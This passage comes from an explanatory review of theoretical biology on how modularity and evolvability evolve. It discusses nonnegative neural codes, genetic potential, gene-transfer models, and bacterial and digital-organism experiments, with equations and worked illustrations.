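Trait values in these gene networks can be negative, which is why mirror images come in pairs. *How to fit in* argues that earlier models of this type borrowed assumptions from artificial neural networks that do not suit natural gene networks, and it requires concentrations to be zero or positive. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a restriction can determine whether modules form.

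Their subject is nerve cells rather than evolution. A set of neurons has to encode several variables, which they call sources, such as an animal's position and the location of a reward. With sources $\mathbf{s}$ and firing rates $\mathbf{z}$,

$$\mathbf{z} = W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \qquad \mathbf{s} = W_{\text{out}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{out}}$$

The code must recover the sources exactly, and no firing rate may be negative. Among all codes that meet these conditions, the best one minimises

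$$\langle \lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2\rangle + \lambda\left(\lVert W_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{out}}\rVert^2\right)$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the data. A code is modular if each neuron depends on at most one source.

We can compare one neuron that encodes $s_1 + s_2$ with two neurons that encode the sources $s_1$ and $s_2$ separately, using two sets of four data points $(s_1, s_2)$. Each neuron has just enough constant activity to keep its rate from going negative. The first set contains the corners of a square, (±1, ±1). The second contains (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so only one source is active at a time. In both sets, the sources have mean 0, range from −1 to 1 and are uncorrelated.

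| Data | Energy of the mixed neuron | Energy of two separate neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Four corners | 6 | 4 |
| One source at a time | 2 | 3 |

If the data include the corners, where both sources are at their extreme values, the sum can fall to −2, so the mixed neuron needs a constant of 2. If only one source is active at a time, the sum never falls below −1, and a constant of 1 is enough. (A complete mixed code also needs a neuron for a combination such as $s_1 - s_2$, and the same comparison applies to it.) Mixing saves energy if the two sources never reach their extreme values together.

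Dorrell and colleagues turn this into an exact condition for any finite data set. For two sources, subtract the means and choose signs so that each source's lowest value is no further from 0 than its highest. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the lowest values and $c$ the average product of the sources. Define

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} m_1^2 & -c \\ -c & m_2^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and, if $F$ is positive definite, draw the ellipse $\mathbf{y}^T F^{-1}\mathbf{y} = 1$. The best code is modular if and only if the ellipse lies within the convex hull of the data, the shape that a stretched rubber band would make around the points. For both of our data sets, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square contains it, but the diamond formed by the other four points does not.

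The condition does not involve $\lambda$, so it doesn't matter how heavily weights are penalized relative to activity. The sources can also be correlated. If all four corners occur, the code is modular at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. But if one corner is missing and the other three are equally common, the condition fails and the best code mixes the sources.

The 2009 model would give different results in these cases. If each output has to equal its own input, the inputs affect the optimum only through $VV^T$. This matrix is a multiple of the identity for both four-point sets, so both lead to a diagonal matrix. Three corners also span both dimensions, so they lead to a matrix close to the identity when $\varepsilon$ is small. The results differ because the 2009 model penalises matrix elements but not activity, allows negative values, and penalises errors instead of forbidding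 them. Its single matrix is also the whole system, so goals that fix what the system does also fix its structure.

In this respect, the neural code resembles the two-layer model of Friedlander and colleagues, where an identity goal did not determine the individual layers. If firing rates could be negative, rotating all of them together would leave the energy, the weight penalties and the recovered sources unchanged, so a mixed code would be as good as a modular one. Requiring nonnegative rates breaks this symmetry, as product-rule mutation did in the two-layer model.

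The theory describes the best code but doesn't explain how evolution or learning would reach it, or account for the order in which data arrive. Dorrell and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks, including one that had to report what was in an image and where it was. Removing combinations at the corners of the data mixed the representations much more than adding correlations that kept the corners.

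The exact condition gives a corner full weight no matter how rarely it occurs, because the code must recover every data point. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best code ignored very rare points. The 2009 model has a similar limit, since a goal stops shaping the matrix once its share of time falls to about $\varepsilon$. A rare combination of subgoals can therefore keep modules apart only if the penalty for failing at it is greater than the benefit of mixing the modules.

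## 2015–2026: Whether fast adaptation is itself selected

Kashtan and colleagues concluded from their linear model that selection favours modular structure because it adapts rapidly, but the model has no competing lineages for selection to act on. Where lineages do compete, selection could favour modular ones because they adapt sooner after each change of goal. This requires that modular solutions to different goals lie close together, and that the benefit outweighs any disadvantage of modularity while the goal stays the same.

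### What a short distance is worth

A rough calculation, meant only as an illustration, gives an idea of the size of the gain. Suppose a lineage needs $d$ mutations to get from its solution for one goal to a solution for the next. Each mutation takes $w$ generations, and individuals that haven't finished adapting lose $s$ in fitness. The lineage then spends $dw$ generations of each epoch maladapted, so

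$$\text{average loss} \approx \frac{s\,d\,w}{E}$$

provided that $dw$ is shorter than the epoch. The logic circuits of 2005 needed two rewired connections, recovered in about five generations and met a new goal every 20. This corresponds to $d = 2$, $w = 2.5$ and $E = 20$. With $s = 0.2$, the average loss is 0.05. If the goal changes only every 2,000 generations, the loss is 0.0005.

A competitor six mutations away would lose 0.15 in the short epochs and 0.0015 in the long ones. Being four mutations closer is therefore worth 0.10 per generation in one case and 0.001 in the other. If the closer design has a structural cost of $c = 0.01$, it wins when epochs are short and loses when they are long. With $\Delta d$ for the difference in distance, the two designs break even at

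$$E^* = \frac{s\,\Delta d\,w}{c} = \frac{0.2 \times 4 \times 2.5}{0.01} = 200$$

The average does not show whether the closer type survives between switches. At each switch, the ratio of the closer type to the other grows by a factor of about $e^{s\,\Delta d\,w} = e^2 \approx 7.4$, however long the epoch is. Between switches, the closer type's fitness disadvantage shrinks that ratio by a factor of $e^{cE}$. For an epoch of 2,000 generations that factor is about 500 million, so in most populations the closer type would die out long before the goal changed.

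The formula leaves out population size, which affects $w$. Larger populations produce each useful mutation sooner, but the mutation must also spread. In a population of 1,000, a mutation with an advantage of 0.2 takes about 35 generations to spread, far longer than 2.5 generations. The circuits recovered quickly, so either selection was stronger than $s = 0.2$ or useful variants were already present when the goal changed.

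Such standing variation can nearly eliminate the wait for the first mutation. Suppose one offspring in 1,000 carries a particular mutation towards the next goal, and the mutation lowers fitness by 0.2 under the current goal. These mutants make up about 0.001/0.2 = 0.5% of the population, or five individuals in 1,000. Individuals with two such mutations make up only about 0.0025%, so a population of 1,000 usually has none. A lineage one mutation away can then respond at once, while a lineage two mutations away has to wait. The formula also does not account for the order of mutations. If the first mutation already helps, as in the XOR circuits, the loss shrinks in stages, but if an intermediate step lowers fitness, the wait can be much longer.

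Even if selection favours short distances, it need not favour modules. A circuit could contain one complete solution for the AND goal and another for the OR goal, neither of them modular, and switch between them by reading its output from a different gate. The distance between goals would then be one, compared with two for the modular circuit. Based on the gate counts for the 2005 circuits, the double circuit needs about 21 gates and the modular one 11. At $E = 20$, the shorter distance gives the double circuit an advantage of 0.025, so the modular circuit wins if the penalty per gate is more than 0.0025.

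The double circuit also tends to decay, because selection doesn't protect the unused half. If mutations break that half at a rate of 0.01 per generation, it survives an epoch of 20 generations 82% of the time, but an epoch of 200 only 14% of the time. Both XOR modules, by contrast, stay in use under either goal. A preference for short distances therefore leads to modules more readily when parts carry a large fitness penalty or unused parts decay quickly.

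### Populations that stay near a boundary

Meyers, Ancel and Lachmann (2005), in *Evolution of Genetic Potential*, studied the case where closeness carries no structural penalty. Their simplest model has one gene with five versions, or alleles, arranged in a pentagon, and each allele can mutate only into its two neighbours. In order around the pentagon, $g_0$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ produce trait A, $g_3$ produces an intermediate trait V, and $g_4$ produces trait B. The environment alternates between favouring A and favouring B. The favoured trait has fitness 2, the other has fitness 1, and V always has fitness 1.5.

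The three alleles for A are equally fit, but only $g_0$ is next to $g_4$. If the environment always favours A, the population settles with 41% of individuals at $g_1$, the allele best protected from harmful mutations, and 29% at each of $g_0$ and $g_2$. About 15% of mutations in individuals with trait A then lead directly to B, compared with 50% if all those individuals had $g_0$.

With epochs of intermediate length, the population stays near $g_0$ and $g_4$. When the environment switches from B to A, the first individuals with trait A usually have $g_0$, because it is one mutation from $g_4$. Spreading to $g_1$ and $g_2$ takes further mutations that bring almost no benefit, and the environment switches back before many have happened. Meyers and colleagues call the resulting sensitivity to mutation "genetic potential". In very long epochs the population has time to spread out. In very short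 ones V takes over, because its fitness of 1.5 exceeds the geometric mean of 1 and 2, about 1.41.

They found the same three stages in a more realistic model of a single position in a protein. Its genotypes are the 64 codons, the three-letter DNA sequences that specify amino acids, and the environment alternates between favouring amino acids that repel water and amino acids that attract it. The range of epoch lengths that keeps the population near a boundary depends on the mutation rate.

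| Mutation rate | Approximate epoch lengths, in generations |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1 to 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 to 10,000,000,000 |

The upper limit is about $10/\mu$ generations in every row, where $\mu$ is the mutation rate. This makes sense if mutation alone carries the population away from the boundary, since a typical lineage mutates about once every $1/\mu$ generations. In the earlier illustration, a structural cost of 0.01 meant that closeness was no longer advantageous after 200 generations. Without that cost, closeness can last for a million generations or more.

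In the codon model, repeated switching moved the population to codons that a single change of environment would not have favoured. With epochs of 100 generations, the lowest genetic potential in the cycle was still higher than the highest value that a population reached after a single change. The population was therefore not simply moving from one trait to the other without getting far, though that is a fair description of the pentagon. Meyers and colleagues nevertheless stay "agnostic" about whether genetic potential is an adaptation or just a product of fluctuating selection.

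Both models assume an infinite population, so chance can't eliminate the rare genotypes near the boundary. They also depend on the same two environments returning. Neither can represent modularity, since a single gene or codon has no parts to group.

### Exchanging blocks of genes

Modular organisms may not always adapt faster. Lorenz and colleagues describe a study by Welch and Waxman of a smooth fitness landscape with one peak, in which each mutation could affect either all traits or only one group of them. Restricting mutations to one group sped up adaptation when a single trait was far from its ideal value, but could slow it down when all traits were equally far away. Modularity helps most when a change of environment affects only one module.

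Sun and Deem (2007), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals*, proposed a different source of fast adaptation: horizontal gene transfer, through which bacteria can acquire DNA from individuals other than their parent. If one individual has a good version of one block of genes and another has a good version of a second block, a transfer can combine them.

Suppose that each block contributes to fitness only through links within it. One individual gets 3 from its first block and 1 from its second, and another gets 1 and 3, so both total 4. If the first individual's second block is replaced with the other's, its total rises to 6. But if many links run between the blocks, the transfer combines genes that have never undergone selection together, and the contribution of those links becomes unpredictable.

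In the model, an individual is a sequence of positions $s_i$, and selection favours low values of

$$H = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{N_D}}\sum_{i \neq j} \sigma_{ij}(s_i, s_j)\,\Delta_{ij}$$

The structure $\Delta$ specifies which positions interact, with $\Delta_{ij} = 1$ if positions $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. The number of links, $N_D$, stays fixed, so modules can't appear just because links disappear. The random numbers $\sigma_{ij}$ represent the environment. The landscape is rugged because a change that improves one interaction often worsens another.

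Sequences evolve quickly and structures slowly. The version in *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals and in Real Networks* (2009) has 300 structures, each with 346 links and its own population of 1,000 sequences. The sequences mutate, exchange blocks and compete as the environment changes. The program then scores each structure by the average fitness of its sequences over many of these changes and keeps the top 5%.

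Modularity, measured as the number of links inside the blocks, starts at the random level of 22 and rises steadily. It stays near 22 if the environment never changes or if sequences can't exchange blocks. Larger environmental changes make it rise faster. More frequent changes do too, until they come so often that sequences don't have time to respond.

In this model, each environmental change redraws some of the interactions at random, regardless of which block the positions belong to, so successive environments share no subgoals or block structure. Modularity comes from the way sequences exchange material, whereas in the linear model of 2009 it had to come from the goals, and unrelated goals like these led to confusion.

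In the basic version, the experimenters also supply the boundaries, because the transferred blocks are the same blocks within which the program counts links. Crossover in Qin and colleagues' simulations helped in a similar way. Modules still formed when transfers began at random positions and had random lengths, although neighbouring positions were still usually transferred together.

A more serious limitation is that the program compares structures only after many changes, so a less modular structure cannot invade during a quiet period. The model shows that modular structures have higher average fitness when lineages compete over long periods, but it assumes that lineages compete this way.

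### How gene transfer and modularity interact

Park, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modularity Enhances the Rate of Evolution in a Rugged Fitness Landscape*, derived the effect mathematically for a similar model. It has $N$ individuals with $L$ positions each, divided into $K$ blocks. Each position mutates at rate $\mu$, and each block is replaced by another individual's version at rate $\nu$. The modularity of the landscape, $M$, is 0 when links are spread evenly and 1 when all of them lie within blocks. Starting from random sequences, average fitness at first follows $2L + at + bt^2$. For a large population,

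$$a \approx 2L, \qquad b \approx -\frac{4L^2}{N} - 4\mu L - 2\nu L\left(1-\frac1K\right)(1-M)$$

The initial slope $a$ doesn't depend on modularity. All three terms in $b$ are negative, so they describe how progress slows down. $M$ appears only in the last term, multiplied by the rate of gene transfer, so modularity has no effect without transfer.

In the example that Park and colleagues use for influenza, $b$ per position is −0.0116 without modularity and −0.0020 with full modularity, while $a$ per position is 0.02 in both cases. After 0.2 units of time, the modular population has gained about 11% more fitness than the nonmodular one. But by the same formula, a population without gene transfer would do just as well as the modular one. At this early stage, transfer only breaks up combinations that work, and modularity prevents this. Any benefit from combining good blocks must come later,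 once selection has had time to produce them.

In simulations with the influenza values, the modular population was fitter until about time 182. After that, the non-modular one was fitter, because allowing links only within blocks rules out many good solutions. Which structure is better therefore depends on how often the environment changes. Park and colleagues compared $M = 0.6$, 0.8 and 1, and found that the value with the highest average fitness fell as changes became rarer. The result depended roughly on the time between changes divided by the share of interactions that each change redrew. For example, redrawing 90% every 90 units of time should have about the same effect as redrawing 50% every 50. This agrees with the earlier illustration, in which closeness helped only in short epochs. However, $M$ is fixed in each run, so the model doesn't show modules evolving.

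Park and colleagues attribute about 25% of the rate at which influenza gains fitness to modularity. They fitted modular and non-modular versions of the model to the virus's average fitness gain over five years, and the non-modular version needed fitness differences 25% larger to match it. Since both versions can fit the data, the comparison doesn't show that the virus has a modular landscape, and they acknowledge that the virus could have reached the same speed in another way.

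Other simulations support a role for recombination. Lorenz and colleagues cite work by Misevic and others in which sexually reproducing digital organisms evolved more modular genomes than asexual ones. They also cite a model of bacterial enzymes by Callahan and others, in which a form of modularity appeared only when there was both gene transfer and continuing pressure to adapt.

*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* models both recombination and shared subgoals. Populations of networks live in different localities, each with its own goal drawn from the same set of subgoals. Without extinctions, the networks became highly optimised for their own locality and were not modular. When local populations occasionally died out, modular networks evolved, because immigrants from neighbouring localities could combine their modules and adapt quickly to the vacated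 locality.

For example, suppose the empty locality requires subgoals P and R. One neighbour has modules for P and Q, and another has modules for R and S. A single exchange between immigrants can bring P and R together, whereas exchanging pieces of two non-modular networks would probably ruin both. Adapting quickly also brings a larger advantage than in a single population, because the first lineage to adapt gains a whole locality. Residents can become less modular while a locality remains occupied, so extinctions have to recur to maintain modularity.

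### Bacteria selected for switching

Wagner (2022) wrote that there was still little experimental evidence on whether natural selection had shaped evolvability. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) tested this in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One type of cell makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of the liquid. Once a mat exists, a second type that makes no cellulose does well, but it uses up the oxygen, which favours mat-formers again.

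The experimenters required four groups of eight lineages to evolve back and forth between the mat type and the non-mat type. A lineage had six days to produce the non-mat type and three days to produce the mat type. The experimenters then started the next round from a single colony of the new type, so the lineage had to produce the other type by a new mutation. If it failed, it went extinct, and a randomly chosen surviving lineage replaced it.

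Two groups evolved defects in DNA repair that raised the mutation rate of the whole genome 300- and 350-fold. A third suffered a mass extinction at the 48th transition. The remaining group went through 80 transitions, and the experimenters identified 548 mutations in its lineages, affecting 84 genes. Over time, one regulatory gene came to dominate, accounting for 306 of 520 transitions.

In 186 of these, a sequence of seven DNA letters within the gene gained or lost copies. Because cells read DNA in groups of three letters, one extra seven-letter copy disrupts the gene and turns the cell into a mat-former. Losing that copy restores the gene, and so does gaining two more, since three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. The more copies there are, the more often DNA replication errors change their number. With five extra copies, the rate of such mutations was more than 10,000 times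 the ancestral rate. As these mutations became common, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per transition.

In terms of the earlier formula, these lineages mainly reduced $w$, the time per mutation. From the beginning, the distance $d$ was often a single mutation, since many mutations could disable the gene. But some of these mutations were easier to reverse than others. A lineage that disabled the gene by adding a repeat was about five times as likely to survive the next transition as one that used any other mutation.

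Barnett and colleagues then made selection stricter. They started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy, reduced the population size 30-fold and allowed only 24 hours for each transition. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and none of these switched back in time. The lineages that had expanded the repeat survived. After ten transitions, the remaining lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16.

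Fast switching also left cells more time in the round to adapt in other ways, a benefit the experimenters hadn't planned. Of 91 switches to the non-mat type that used the repeat, 19 came with additional mutations, compared with 10 of 167 switches by other routes. Some of these mutations increased fitness.

*Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* adds supporting evidence from a related experiment, in which bacterial lineages had to alternate between two stages of a simple life cycle. Their ability to switch was central to maintaining fitness. When the experimenters removed reliable switching in a control treatment, it evolved again.

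The repeat is strong evidence that selection among lineages can improve evolvability, but it isn't evidence for modularity. A mutable switch evolved inside one gene, which doesn't require regrouping the connections between genes. A later review, *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, says the experiment proves that evolvability is "not just a by-product". That conclusion is reasonable for this switch but may not hold for modules, which can arise as by-products of duplication, mutation rules or connection costs.

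### Digital organisms at three speeds

Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, studied closeness without forcing lineages to go extinct. They used Avida, a software world in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete for space. Each world held up to 22,500 programs of 100 instructions each. Programs could run faster by performing logic tasks. There were two environments, and each rewarded a different set of tasks and penalised the tasks rewarded in the other.

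The environment switched about every 3, 30 or 300 generations, stayed constant, or changed at random. After about 30,000 generations, Kumawat and colleagues took the most common program from each of 20 populations per treatment and tested all the programs within two mutations of it, more than three million in each case. They counted how many were perfectly adapted to the other environment.

| Environment | Median number of such mutants |
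|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Random changes | 16 |
| Switch every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Switch every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |

In the 30-generation treatment, these mutants made up about 1.5% of those tested. Random changes in the goals had little effect, so the goals had to recur. Lineages that evolved under the fastest switching tracked their environment poorly, so epochs of intermediate length again worked best.

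After a switch, successful lineages were perfectly adapted within a median of 3 updates (Avida's unit of time) in the 30-generation treatment and 19 updates in the 300-generation treatment. A generation takes about 10 updates, so in the 30-generation treatment the right mutants must often have been present already or appeared almost immediately. Standing variation, which the formula leaves out, may therefore account for much of the advantage of being near a boundary.

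The nearby mutants also reflected the past environments. Tasks that the same environment had rewarded tended to occur together in mutants, and tasks from opposite environments tended not to. This pattern resembles the learned correlations in the networks of Kouvaris and colleagues and is the closest that either experiment comes to modularity. But it is a pattern in the mutants' behavior, and Kumawat and colleagues did not measure whether the instructions for different tasks formed separate groups. Instructions without such groups could produce the same pattern if single mutations changed several tasks at once.

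They also tested programs in an environment with 127 unfamiliar tasks. When the mutation rate had been fixed throughout, the environment in which the programs had evolved made no clear difference. When the mutation rate could evolve, programs from the 30-generation treatment had kept a high rate, and they typically learned 42 of the new tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor. A higher mutation rate therefore helped with new goals, whereas closeness had helped with familiar ones. Modules might do better than closeness if a new goal recombined old subgoals, as in the simulations of Parter and colleagues, but the 127 tasks didn't test this.

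### Selection without foresight

The bacteria became more evolvable through mutations that each had an immediate benefit. Before the repeat began to expand, a series of mutations alternately weakened the regulatory gene and restored its effect, and each spread because it produced the type of cell that selection favoured at the time. Several of the restoring mutations worked by making the gene more active, until its activity was 30 times the ancestral level. High activity also makes the repeat more likely to slip, so mutability increased as a side effect.

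Lineages can therefore differ in evolvability without any loss of fitness if the current goal has several equally good solutions. The alleles $g_0$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ in the pentagon are another example. When the goal next switches, selection favours the lineages that happen to be closer to the new goal. Modular circuits could spread in this way if they were no less fit than non-modular ones, although in the XOR circuits the spare gate that allows a quick switch still lowers fitness.

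If closeness does carry a disadvantage within each round, the penalty for slow adaptation has to be large to outweigh it. In the bacterial experiment, failure meant extinction. A lineage with a 10% risk of extinction at each transition has a 35% chance of surviving ten transitions, compared with 5% for a lineage with a 26% risk. This sevenfold difference could outweigh a considerable disadvantage within each round. Barnett and colleagues accept that such strict conditions are probably rare in nature, but suggest that disease-causing bacteria face something similar because they must evade the immune system of each new host.

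The structure also has to stay with the variants it helps produce. In an asexual population it does, because offspring inherit the whole genome. In a population that exchanges genes freely, a useful new variant can move into less modular genomes, which then benefit without having helped produce it. Recombination makes modules more useful but can therefore also weaken selection for them. Sun and Deem's model avoids this conflict by letting sequences exchange blocks only with others of the same structure.

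A direct test for the logic circuits would be to repeat the 2005 simulations with a single lineage that keeps a mutation only if it doesn't reduce current fitness. Such a lineage has no faster-adapting competitors to lose to. If it became as modular under changing goals as the original populations did, competition between lineages would not be needed to explain modularity. If modules appeared only in populations, and became rarer as epochs grew longer, selection for short mutational distance would be a much stronger explanation.
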